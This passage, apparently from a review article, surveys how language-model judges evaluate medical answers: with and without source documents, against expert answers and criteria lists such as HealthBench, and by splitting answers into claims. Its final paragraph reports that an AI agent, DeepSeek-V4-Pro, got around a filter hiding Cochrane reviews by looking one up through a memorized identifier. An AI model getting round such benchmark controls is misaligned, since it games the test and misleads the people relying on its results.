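The gain also depended on where the evidence for an error lies, as the argument from identical answers predicts. Before scoring, the team coded 49 types of error by how much of that evidence lies outside the answer. Adding the source lowered the share of errors found by an average of 10 percentage points when the error was visible in the answer itself, but raised it by 21 points when the error was visible only in the source. The rank correlation between the coding and the gain was 0.65, or 0.58 without two sets of translations on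 which the source had made the judge worse. Checking the answer for internal contradictions could not replace the source, because an answer can be consistent with itself and still contradict its source. Without the source, Gemini found 65% of errors, but only 30% when it checked for internal contradictions.

In some settings the source made little difference. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, where the judge had the evidence but apparently could not use it. A judge's own knowledge can also lead it to reject correct answers. On general-knowledge questions, Gemini flagged 54% of correct answers when given the question and answer, 20% when given the answer alone, and 15% when given the question, answer and supporting text. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer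 and reject any that differed. This explanation is unproven, because the two prompts without the supporting text also differed in wording.

These errors matter more when a system acts on the verdict. In another experiment, a small model revised its answers to 300 general-knowledge questions after reading a judge's report, and a program compared the revised answers with the known ones. When Gemini judged without the source, its reports lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%. Simply telling the model to revise lowered it to 74%, so the reports did no measurable harm beyond that of revising. When Gemini had the source, its reports raised the share from 77% to 78%, a gain within the margin of error. Claude Haiku's reports lowered accuracy by about 7 points without the source and raised it by about 16 points with it.

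This study warrants caution, partly because none of its seven datasets is mainly medical and its three authors work for a company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 specific predictions before running the tests, but kept them in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the timing. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. The comparisons of the three judges on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth were among those that met their thresholds. Many of the failures came from attempts to calculate in advance which individual items would benefit most.

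### Invented medical answers

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for medicine. It uses 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a dataset that pairs biomedical research questions with text from PubMed abstracts. A language model read each question, the text and the true answer, then wrote a wrong answer of about the same length. Three other models had to choose between the two answers without seeing the abstract. The researchers kept a wrong answer if it fooled at least one model, and rated it easy, medium or hard according to how many it fooled. If repeated attempts fooled none, they kept the attempt closest to the true answer and rated it easy.

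Fourteen models then judged whether answers were invented, with and without the text from the abstract.

| Judges | F1 without the text | F1 with the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 |
| Nine other general models, average | 0.533 | 0.784 |
| Four medically tuned models, average | 0.522 | 0.660 |

The nine individual scores that Pandit and colleagues list average 0.554 and 0.789, slightly different from the averages they state. If half the answers were invented, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was about 0.73 without the text and 0.88 with it. On the hard items, its F1 rose from 0.625 to 0.811. The smaller models' main problem without the text was that they missed errors. Gemma-2-9B's scores imply that it caught about 40% of the invented answers without the text and 87% with it.

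Without the text, the medically tuned models did no better than the general ones, which counts against Pandit and colleagues' suggestion that the tuned models gained less because they had already learned specialist knowledge. The tuned models' results also varied widely. With the text, OpenBioLLM-8B fell from 0.484 to 0.424, while Llama3-Med42-8B rose from 0.416 to 0.797, the largest gain of any model in the study. With only four models that differ so much, the average is weak evidence about medical tuning in general.

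Letting a model answer "not sure" helped less than showing it the source document. Without the document, this option raised GPT-4o's F1 to 0.795, but GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers. It scored higher when it had the document, and it judged every answer.

The researchers selected the invented answers in a way that exaggerates the benefit of showing the abstract. They kept answers that had fooled GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-7B without the abstract, then tested the same three models as judges. With the abstract, these three improved by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.21 for the other six models in the general average. Even 0.21 is probably too high, since an answer that fools one model often fools others.

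Tests that use invented answers can also understate how useful the source is. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small detector on HaluEval, a general set of true and invented texts, and then removed the source from the test items. The detector's F1 on question answering fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, which the paper attributes to the implausible names or numbers that invented answers often contain. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini, which had no such training, on questions from the same dataset and measured a balanced accuracy of 0.645 without the source and 0.852 with it. A detector that has learned what invented answers look like may do much worse on the mistakes that language models make unprompted.

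The judges in MedHallu are about two years old. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a more recent system for screening answers to patients, reached an F1 of 0.785 on 200 MedHallu items, but it reports only one condition, so it does not show how much the abstract helps. Newer models have probably learned more of the older literature behind PubMedQA, which would narrow the gap between judging with and without the abstract on those questions. That would not help them judge answers about a trial published last month.

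### When the source also decides the right verdict

The comparisons above share a weakness because their labels come from the source document. In LLM-AggreFact, a claim counts as unsupported if the document does not back it. RAGTruth's annotators marked errors by comparing answers with the retrieved passages. A judge that receives the source has the same evidence as the people who labeled the data, while a judge without it has to guess what that evidence was.

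Specialists' labels can also depend on the same text the judge sees. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts and the language-model judge both checked facts against the abstract and plain-language summary of a Cochrane review, a systematic review of medical evidence. *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (2026) uses PubMedQA, but counts an answer as supported only if it agrees with the expert answer and the abstract backs it. In Han and colleagues' test on solar cells, the computed answer was both the judge's reference and the standard for its verdicts, so the high agreement (a kappa of 0.98) is not surprising.

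The choice of label can change how many claims a judge flags. Suppose that of 100 claims, 50 are true and in the source, 20 are true but not in the source, and 30 are false. A judge that knows exactly which claims are true but has not seen the source flags the 30 false ones. If another judge reads the source perfectly and flags everything that is not in it, it flags 50.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy for support | Balanced accuracy for truth |
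|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth, has no source | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reads the source, knows nothing else | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Each judge is perfect by one standard, so their ranking depends entirely on which labels are used. This is why *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, treats a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together.

Support is the right standard for deciding whether a citation backs a claim or a summary matches a patient's record. The judge needs the document for these tasks, so its built-in advantage is not a problem, and the experiments show how well it checks claims against the document. Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact is just under 0.8, so judges still make many mistakes even when they have the evidence. But these figures cannot show that a judge with a source is better at telling true claims from false ones,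 because that also depends on whether the source is correct, up to date and complete enough.

MedHallu mixes the two standards. It counts answers that miss the point of the question or leave out essential details as hallucinations. One of its illustrations is the answer "Penicillin kills bacteria" to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. The statement is true, but a judge that passed it for that reason would be marked wrong. Misreadings of the question make up 76% of the dataset, and the illustration for that category is also a true statement about vitamin C.

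Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured what happens when a judge applies the wrong standard. They collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. Annotators marked an answer wrong only if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim, and they could look up other sources when the reference was not enough to decide. Two annotators agreed well on a sample of 300 (kappa 0.81).

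A correct answer with an extra true detail passes this test, but a judge that expects the reference to support every word will fail it. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges on answers from three models. In most pairings of judge and model, the judge's verdicts matched the annotators' more closely when the prompt asked whether the answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it. False alarms also made up a smaller share of the judge's errors. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes the same problem in medical notes, which include clinicians' inferences that nobody stated during the visit. For instance, a metformin prescription suggests type 2 diabetes even if nobody mentions the diagnosis.

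Valjakka and colleagues' annotators still started from the reference. A cleaner test of factuality would use labels from experts who had not seen the judge's reference. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) come closest in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*. They built a system that answers questions about rare neuromuscular diseases from a knowledge graph with PubMed citations. Neurologists rated its answers and those of plain GPT-4.1 from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without knowing which system wrote which answer. Three language models, all from 2024, rated the answers twice. The second time, they also received a report that showed which cited articles existed, what their titles were and whether they concerned the right diseases, but did not include the articles themselves.

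Without the report, the judges gave GPT-4.1 an average of 4.34 for verifiability, although its answers contained almost no citations, none of them relevant. With the report, they gave it 1.38. They also agreed more with one another on verifiability, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from −0.09 to 0.89. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The judges' agreement with the clinicians hardly changed. The table shows the correlations over about 72 answers.

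| Quality | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Usefulness for deciding what to do | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Precision about timing | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Safety for non-specialists | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Completeness | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The neurologists penalized missing citations less than the judges did, giving GPT-4.1 average verifiability scores between 2.4 and 3.0. One trainee among them marked the new system down for citing sources for facts that every specialist knows. So the report made the judges consistent, but they applied a stricter standard of verifiability than the clinicians did.

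This is weak evidence against giving judges a source. The judge models were old, the researchers were testing their own system, and a list of citations is a poor substitute for the articles. The result also depends on whose ratings are used. With a different pair of neurologists and fewer answers, the correlation for verifiability with the report was 0.73. The two senior neurologists' safety scores for the same 11 answers had a correlation of −0.09, so no judge could have matched both.

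## Checking against an expert's answer or a list of criteria

Many medical questions have no document to check an answer against. When a patient sends a photograph of a rash, for example, usually no single article contains what a dermatologist would say about it. Researchers therefore ask specialists to write either a reference answer or a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. The judge then compares the language model's answer with what the specialists wrote.

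### How a judge uses an expert's answer

The judge's prompt contains the question, the expert's answer and the answer to be graded. In *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, the judge rates how closely the two answers agree on a scale from 1 to 10. It is told to consider how any differences would affect the patient, but never to rely on its own medical knowledge.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and has only three scores. An answer scores 1 if its explanation, next steps, warnings and level of urgency match those in a physician's answer and it adds nothing false. It scores 0.5 if, for example, it leaves out one warning, and 0 if it contains an error that could harm the patient or is dangerously more or less urgent than the physician's answer.

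Rules like these catch omissions, which a judge with only a source can easily miss. An article about isotretinoin might support every sentence of an answer that never tells a pregnant woman to stop taking it. But an expert's answer gives conclusions, usually without the evidence. If the answer under review mentions a drug interaction that the physician left out, the judge can't use the physician's answer to check it. The judge in *MediQAl* is not allowed to use its own knowledge, so it cannot tell a helpful addition from an invented one. The judge in *ThReadMed-QA* must reject false additions, but often has only its own knowledge to identify them.

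### No expert answer, one, or several

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) measured how much expert answers help. Its main comparison used patients' questions about skin conditions and wounds, with photographs and several reference answers for each question. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller open model answered the questions. Two dermatologists rated the English answers about skin, and two other doctors rated those about wounds, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The doctors could see the reference answers but were free to disagree with them.

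GPT-4o and Gemini then rated the answers with zero to three reference answers in the prompt. With no reference answers, they had only the question and the photographs to judge by. The table shows how well their ratings matched the doctors' overall ratings, measured by the average of three standard correlation coefficients.

| Reference answers in the prompt | GPT-4o, skin | Gemini, skin | GPT-4o, wounds | Gemini, wounds |
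|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 0.138 | 0.242 | 0.193 |
| One | 0.422 | 0.443 | 0.316 | 0.248 |
| Two | 0.390 | 0.458 | 0.354 | 0.293 |
| Three | 0.380 | 0.414 | 0.383 | 0.371 |

The first reference answer more than doubled the correlation on skin questions and raised it by about 30% on wound questions. Adding more answers improved it further on wound questions, but on skin questions both judges did worse with three answers than with one. Yim and colleagues suggest that the skin answers varied too much, with several different answers to some questions. Some of the skin answers also came from online forums.

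Using more expert answers can raise or lower a judge's accuracy, depending on how often those answers support wrong statements. Suppose that each expert answer independently supports a given correct statement 70% of the time and a given wrong one 5% of the time, and that the judge passes any statement supported by at least one answer. With one expert answer, balanced accuracy is (0.70 + 0.95)/2, or about 0.83. With three, the judge passes 1 − 0.3³ = 97% of correct statements and still flags 0.95³ = 86% of wrong ones, so balanced accuracy rises to about 0.92. But if the experts disagree so much that each answer supports a given wrong statement 30% of the time, going from one answer to three lowers balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.66.

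The best correlation in the table, 0.458, is modest. On the skin questions, GPT-4o with three reference answers did no better than BLEURT, an older measure of how similar two texts are (both 0.38). On the wound questions, BLEURT reached only 0.26.

In a second experiment, Yim and colleagues treated one of the three expert answers to each wound question as if a model had written it. GPT-4o graded that expert answer against the other two, and graded its own answers against all three.

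| Answer being graded | GPT-4o's score, English | Human experts' score, English | GPT-4o's score, Chinese | Human experts' score, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.552 | 0.975 | 0.660 | 0.975 |
| GPT-4o's answer | 0.615 | 0.863 | 0.783 | 0.661 |

Experts accepted nearly all of their colleagues' answers, but the GPT-4o judge gave those answers little more than half marks in English. It also ranked its own answers above the experts', while the human experts ranked them below. The comparison favors GPT-4o, because its answers had three references to match and the experts' had two, and because it was grading its own answers. These advantages don't explain the experts' low scores as easily. Those scores may be low because two doctors can give good advice about the same wound and mention different things.

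### One right answer or many acceptable ones

Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference can undo the benefit of having the source. In their test on news summaries, they also gave Gemini a correct human-written summary, either alone or with the article. Precision in the table is the share of flagged sentences that contained an error.

| Material given to the judge | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
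|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Giving the judge the article raised its precision by 0.195, but adding the summary removed 0.160 (82%) of that gain. With both texts, the judge found 93% of the errors, compared with 84% with the article alone, but it flagged more than twice as many correct sentences. A summary covers only some of an article's points, and the judge apparently treated a sentence as unsupported when the reference summary did not mention the point, even though the article did.

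Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the summary because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one. They did not test this explanation. The result comes from one dataset and one judge, although two repeat runs gave almost the same figures.

On general-knowledge questions with a single right answer, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.852 with the supporting text. Adding the reference answer to the supporting text raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05. Part of the benefit arises because correct answers in this test repeat the reference, which makes them easy to recognize as correct. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it was 88% with the reference and 85% with the text. The large gains from expert answers in *No Free Labels* also came mostly from questions with one right result,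 such as a lease expense.

Some medical questions have one right answer, such as the name of a drug's target, while others, such as how to care for a slow-healing wound, have many acceptable answers. Physicians disagree about which answers are correct even on exam questions, which look like the first kind. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, built a benchmark called MedQADE from German medical flashcards with one missing word or phrase. Five models filled in the gap on 3,800 cards. Physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained, using the card's own answer as a guide. On the 200 cards that all ten physicians rated, the average kappa between pairs of physicians was only 0.612.

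Nine language models graded the same answers by the same criteria. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict, compared with an average of 0.709 between a single physician and the majority of the other nine. The weakest, the small Gemma 3 4B, had a kappa of 0.327. Philipp and colleagues did not compare judging with and without the card's answer, so these figures show how closely a model can agree with physicians on short answers, but not how much a reference contributes.

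The judges also differed from the physicians in ways that the kappas don't show. Five of them had written some of the answers, and four of those five rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, so its verdicts could not be used to identify which answers to send to a specialist.

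In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether answers to French medical questions meant the same as the expected ones. The judges' agreement with experts also varied substantially depending on which model had written the answer, which makes comparisons between models less reliable even when a reference is available.

How much a reference helps also depends on the instructions given with it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two responses to general, non-medical requests. GPT-4o wrote the references, and human preferences determined the correct choices. The models' average accuracy was 72.3% with a standard prompt and no reference, and 74.0% with a similar prompt that included the reference. It reached 79.1% with a more explicit prompt,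 which told the models to check facts against the reference and to discourage material that went beyond it.

Weaker judges gained most. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.2% to 85.9%. References even helped on summaries, where the explicit prompt beat the team's reference-free prompt by 3.5 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result on news summaries. A judge that chooses between two responses can penalize both for departing from the reference and still pick the better one, but when a judge rules on each sentence, every such penalty is a false alarm. Another difference is that Shi and colleagues measured which response people preferred, and a preferred response can still contain factual errors.

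### Lists of criteria

A judge with a list of criteria checks only the points on the list, so an answer isn't marked down for unusual wording or a harmless extra detail. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria.

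Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and the judge decides for one criterion at a time whether the answer meets it. The score for a conversation is:

score = (points of all criteria met) / (total of the positive points)

Suppose a list of criteria for chest pain gives 9 points for advice to call an ambulance, 6 for advice not to drive, and −8 for advice to wait until morning. An answer that gives the first two scores 15/15, or 1. An answer that suggests waiting until morning and calling an ambulance if the pain persists could score (9 − 8)/15, or 0.07.

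HealthBench's original judge was GPT-4.1. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, reports that it agreed with physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.709, close to the agreement between physicians. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge that always answered "met" could not exceed 0.5. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, on OpenAI's set of physician labels, compared with 0.672 for the physicians themselves. The set's 29,511 verdicts cover only HealthBench's 34 "consensus" criteria, which are much more general than the criteria written for a single conversation.

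In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the more specific kind. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, and physicians gave 997 verdicts on whether answers met individual criteria. Nine judge configurations had F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851 against the physicians' final verdicts, while two physicians working independently had an F1 score of 0.756 against each other. This comparison favours the judges, because the final verdicts came after a review that settled the physicians' disagreements. Still, good judges seem to apply a written criterion about as consistently as a physician does.

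The criteria themselves can be wrong. In one conversation about chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told a user in Japan to call 119 for an ambulance. The answer scored only 0.51 on a machine-translated list, because the original conversation was Brazilian and the list awarded points for Brazilian emergency numbers. The same answer scored 0.84 on the adapted list. Hisada and colleagues also found faults in HealthBench itself. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid advice, and one list both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control were faults in the original HealthBench.

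Two judges can also apply the same criteria with different strictness. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models tested than a judge that the researchers had aligned with physicians. The size of the difference varied by model, so the two judges also ranked the models differently. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.636, which without ties means that they put 10 of the 55 pairs of models in opposite order.

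Giving a judge criteria can still work much better than only asking it for a score. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared a judge's scores, with and without criteria, to those of two physicians. The correlation was 0.54 with criteria and 0.26 without, and the latter was not clearly different from zero.

OpenAI later released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, which uses conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians. Three or more physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each conversation, which should remove some of the contradictions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.4 outscored doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI developed both the model and the benchmark, and the higher score means only that the model's answers met more of the criteria.

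Criteria can also come from a published source instead of a physician's judgment. Gumus's own benchmark takes its criteria from 50 recent Cochrane reviews. An answer gains points for getting an effect's direction, size and level of certainty right, and loses points for overclaiming. A program, not the judge, checks whether the system retrieved the articles it cites. In a test on empty answers, the judge penalized the answer as a refusal in 14 of 30 cases, so Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal. Physicians have not finished reviewing these criteria.

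### Three facts per patient

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) shortened the list of criteria to what a busy doctor could write for each patient. For each of 30 hospital patients, senior physicians chose three facts that a discharge summary must not omit, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. Ten language models then voted on whether a machine-written summary contained each fact. Seven physicians answered the same question, and their majority verdict served as the standard.

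On summaries from a system that used GPT-4o, the ten-model jury had a kappa of 0.81 with the physicians' majority. A single physician had an average kappa of 0.67 with the majority of the other six. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.29, so the jury was at least about as good as one physician but not clearly better. On summaries from a second system, which used DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 above the single-physician average.

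The jury agreed with the physicians much more than any of its members did alone. But in MedQADE, the best five-model panel had almost exactly the same kappa as Gemini 3 Flash alone. Deciding whether a summary mentions a skin cancer on the right cheek requires careful reading but little medical knowledge. Models may make more independent mistakes on such a task than when recalling facts, which would make voting more useful.

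The jury also looked for statements that contradicted the chosen facts. It flagged a summary that described a patient as starting the blood thinner apixaban, when the patient had switched to it from another drug. The kappas, however, cover only the checks for whether facts were present. A summary that contains all three facts could also include an invented allergy without losing a point, because no physician would think to write "does not mention a penicillin allergy" for a patient who has never had one.

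### Errors that nobody anticipated

A false statement lowers a criteria score only if it changes the verdict on a criterion. An answer that recommends an overdose of paracetamol still meets the criterion "recommends paracetamol". To catch the error, the criterion has to state the maximum dose, so its author must have anticipated an overdose. An invented study or an unnecessary second diagnosis may not affect any criterion. A judge ignores additions that the list does not cover, but tends to reject them when given an expert's answer that does not mention them.

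Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this by adding errors to answers. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. A second model, which did not see the criteria, inserted one error into an answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and fabricated evidence. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

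The benchmarks' own lists of criteria often gave the original answer and the version with an error the same score. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored about the same as the safe original. The lists worked best when a criterion stated the fact that the error contradicted, and worst on additional or unexpected errors.

The same researchers used 490 pairs of true and invented answers from MedHallu to test which criteria helped tell them apart. They measured how often the true answer scored higher, counting ties as half. On the hardest pairs, very specific lists of criteria reached 0.792. When the researchers removed the criteria about particular medical facts, this fell to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. These lists had an unusual advantage, because the model that wrote them was given the text on which the true answer was based.

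A catch-all criterion such as "contains no medical errors" would cover everything in principle, but it gives the judge no fact to compare the answer with, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, as in reference-free evaluation. Consistent with this, results with one general list depended heavily on which model was the judge, and they differed less between judges as the lists became more specific.

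In *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) had language models write the criteria from retrieved medical sources, to try to anticipate more errors. GPT-4.1 then compared pairs of answers to HealthBench questions. The answers in each pair differed in one critical clinical fact.

| Criteria given to the judge | Preferred the correct answer | Tie |
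|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% |
| One general list for all questions | 27.8% | 70.4% |
| List that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone | 30.4% | 68.6% |
| List that models wrote from retrieved sources | 38.2% | 61.8% |

With the list from retrieved sources, the judge never preferred the wrong answer, but it still found no difference in most pairs. The test may even have been easy, since Farrow and colleagues note that its errors were designed to contradict the criteria. The lists from retrieved sources also covered only half of the points in the physicians' lists for the same conversations, so even a list written from medical sources can omit much of what a physician would check.

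Farrow and colleagues improved detection by adding criteria for the types of error they had inserted. This is possible only when someone knows what to look for. Checking an answer's facts against retrieved documents caught some of the errors the criteria had missed, without anyone naming them in advance. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been justified, because o3 can make mistakes of its own.

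## Splitting an answer into claims, and what remains unchecked

Checking an answer against sources can catch errors that no list of criteria anticipates. But a long answer usually mixes right and wrong statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use. Many evaluation systems therefore split the answer into claims. They discard opinions, greetings and other text that no source could confirm, check each remaining claim, and average the verdicts.

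### The original method

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, popularized this procedure. They chose a unit smaller than the sentence because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. An answer's score is:

FActScore = (claims that the source supports) / (all claims in the answer)

A model's score is the average over its answers, leaving out refusals. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these roughly meet the assumptions. Medical answers and sources often don't meet them. For example, the two abstracts on aprotinin disagree, and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong approval date.

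Freelance annotators checked biographies of 183 people written by three early systems. ChatGPT then judged the same biographies with and without passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the share of claims accepted in each check.

| Biographies written by | Human annotators | ChatGPT, no passages | ChatGPT, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
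| Perplexity | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

ChatGPT ranked the most accurate system last without the passages, but with them it ranked the systems correctly and its scores came within seven points of the annotators' each time. A smaller judge based on LLaMA 7B still wrongly ranked ChatGPT above Perplexity when it had the passages.

### Why medical advice is hard to split

A biography consists mostly of plain statements about one person. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) point out in *MedScore* that medical answers also contain commands ("Start with small steps"), hypothetical situations, sympathy, and remarks that make sense only for one patient.

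Conditions are the most dangerous thing to lose when splitting an answer into claims. One answer included the advice that if certain tests are rare, a doctor may recommend a specialist who knows them better. Given FActScore's instructions, GPT-4o mini split this into separate claims, including "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". In the same way, "If you are pregnant, stop taking isotretinoin" could become "You are pregnant" and "Stop taking isotretinoin". No article can confirm the first claim, and the second is wrong for most patients who take the drug.

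MedScore uses a prompt with eight medical examples that tells the model to keep conditions and to rewrite commands as statements. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which was designed for general text, is stricter. It extracts only claims about a single event or state that a source could confirm, and it leaves out advice. That works for history questions, but advice is often the main content of a medical answer.

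Huang and colleagues compared the three methods on 300 answers. These were doctors' replies from Reddit that a language model had rewritten in the style of a chatbot. Two annotators labeled the claims from three of the answers by hand.

| Method | Claims from three answers | Valid claims | Answers with no claims, of all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 (19%) | 0% |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 (72%) | 0% |
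| VeriScore | 10 | 9 (90%) | 15% |

Three answers are a small sample, and the team had developed MedScore on this collection. They also tried the methods on health answers from Yahoo, which are shorter and more colloquial. VeriScore found no claims in 54% of those answers, and MedScore found none in 10%. The team used an automatic measure to estimate how many claims came from checkable passages, with a penalty for skipping checkable answers. MedScore scored 63%, FActScore 60% and VeriScore 47%. MedScore's lead over FActScore is small, although the measure does not account for lost conditions or repeated claims.

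MedScore also loses warnings. One Yahoo user had heard of people taking laxatives to lose weight quickly, but did not recommend it. MedScore extracted the claim "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss", and none of its other claims included the user's advice against laxatives.

Both the method and the material given to the judge change the final score. The table shows the average share of claims judged true in the Reddit answers.

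| Splitting method | GPT-4o, no source | OpenBioLLM-70B, no source | Doctor's original reply | Medical articles and textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32% | 84% | 81% | 45% |
| MedScore | 70% | 95% | 93% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 82% | 94% | 94% | 65% |

The same collection of answers can therefore score from 32% to 95%. GPT-4o rejected many of FActScore's invalid claims, while OpenBioLLM accepted most of them. VeriScore's averages leave out the 44 answers in which it found nothing to check. A factuality score means little unless the developer also reports how the system split the answers into claims and what it checked those claims against.

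### Precision and recall

FActScore and MedScore measure precision, which is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. A model can raise its precision by making fewer claims. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate short biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Recall measures this kind of omission:

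precision = (supported claims) / (claims in the answer)

recall = (important facts that the answer covers) / (important facts in the reference)

Suppose an answer makes 10 claims. The sources support 6 and fail to support 2, and there is no source for the other 2. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, if the evaluator leaves out the 2 claims without a source, and 6/10, or 60%, if it counts them as errors. If a specialist lists 12 important facts and the answer covers 6, recall is 50% either way. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, is 0.60 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

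Measuring recall normally requires a list of what the answer should have included. VeriScore instead sets a target number of claims, K, and calculates recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models made. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims. If the typical answer makes 10 claims and 6 are supported, its recall is 60% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Under either rule, an answer that replaces a vital warning with a trivial supported fact gets the same recall.

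Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the list from retrieved documents and weight it by importance. A language model extracts facts from the documents, then rates each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic (s). The weight of a fact is:

importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

The constants α and β set how much each rating counts, and both are 1 in the combined score. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts.

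Suppose that 4 of the 12 facts in the example are essential, with ratings of 5 and 5 and a weight of 2 each, and the other 8 are minor, with ratings of 2 and 2 and a weight of 0.5 each. The weights add up to 12. Weighted recall is 9/12, or 75%, for an answer with all 4 essential facts and 2 minor ones, and 3/12, or 25%, for an answer with only 6 minor facts. Unweighted recall is 50% for both.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on general, non-medical prompts. The models covered a few highly important facts more reliably than they covered the full list. How much they left out depended heavily on the prompts. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 39% and an unweighted recall of 43% on one set of prompts, but 33% and 7% on another.

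The retrieved documents probably lacked a lot of relevant information too. On biographies of the same 183 people that Min and colleagues used, no model's precision was above 14%, while human annotators had given the original ChatGPT 58%. Newer models are unlikely to be that much worse. The importance ratings also come from a language model, so that model's knowledge partly determines which omissions count.

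### Agents' conclusions against Cochrane reviews

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, first released in June 2026, applies precision and recall to medical research. Its benchmark turns the objectives of each Cochrane review into a question and uses the review authors' conclusions as the list of facts to cover. AI agents search the web and answer in a paragraph. The main test had 268 questions from reviews published after the models' training data ended.

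A filter hid the Cochrane reviews and later publications so that the agents could not copy the conclusions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around it by using an identifier it had memorized to look up a review in another database. The researchers then blocked this workaround.

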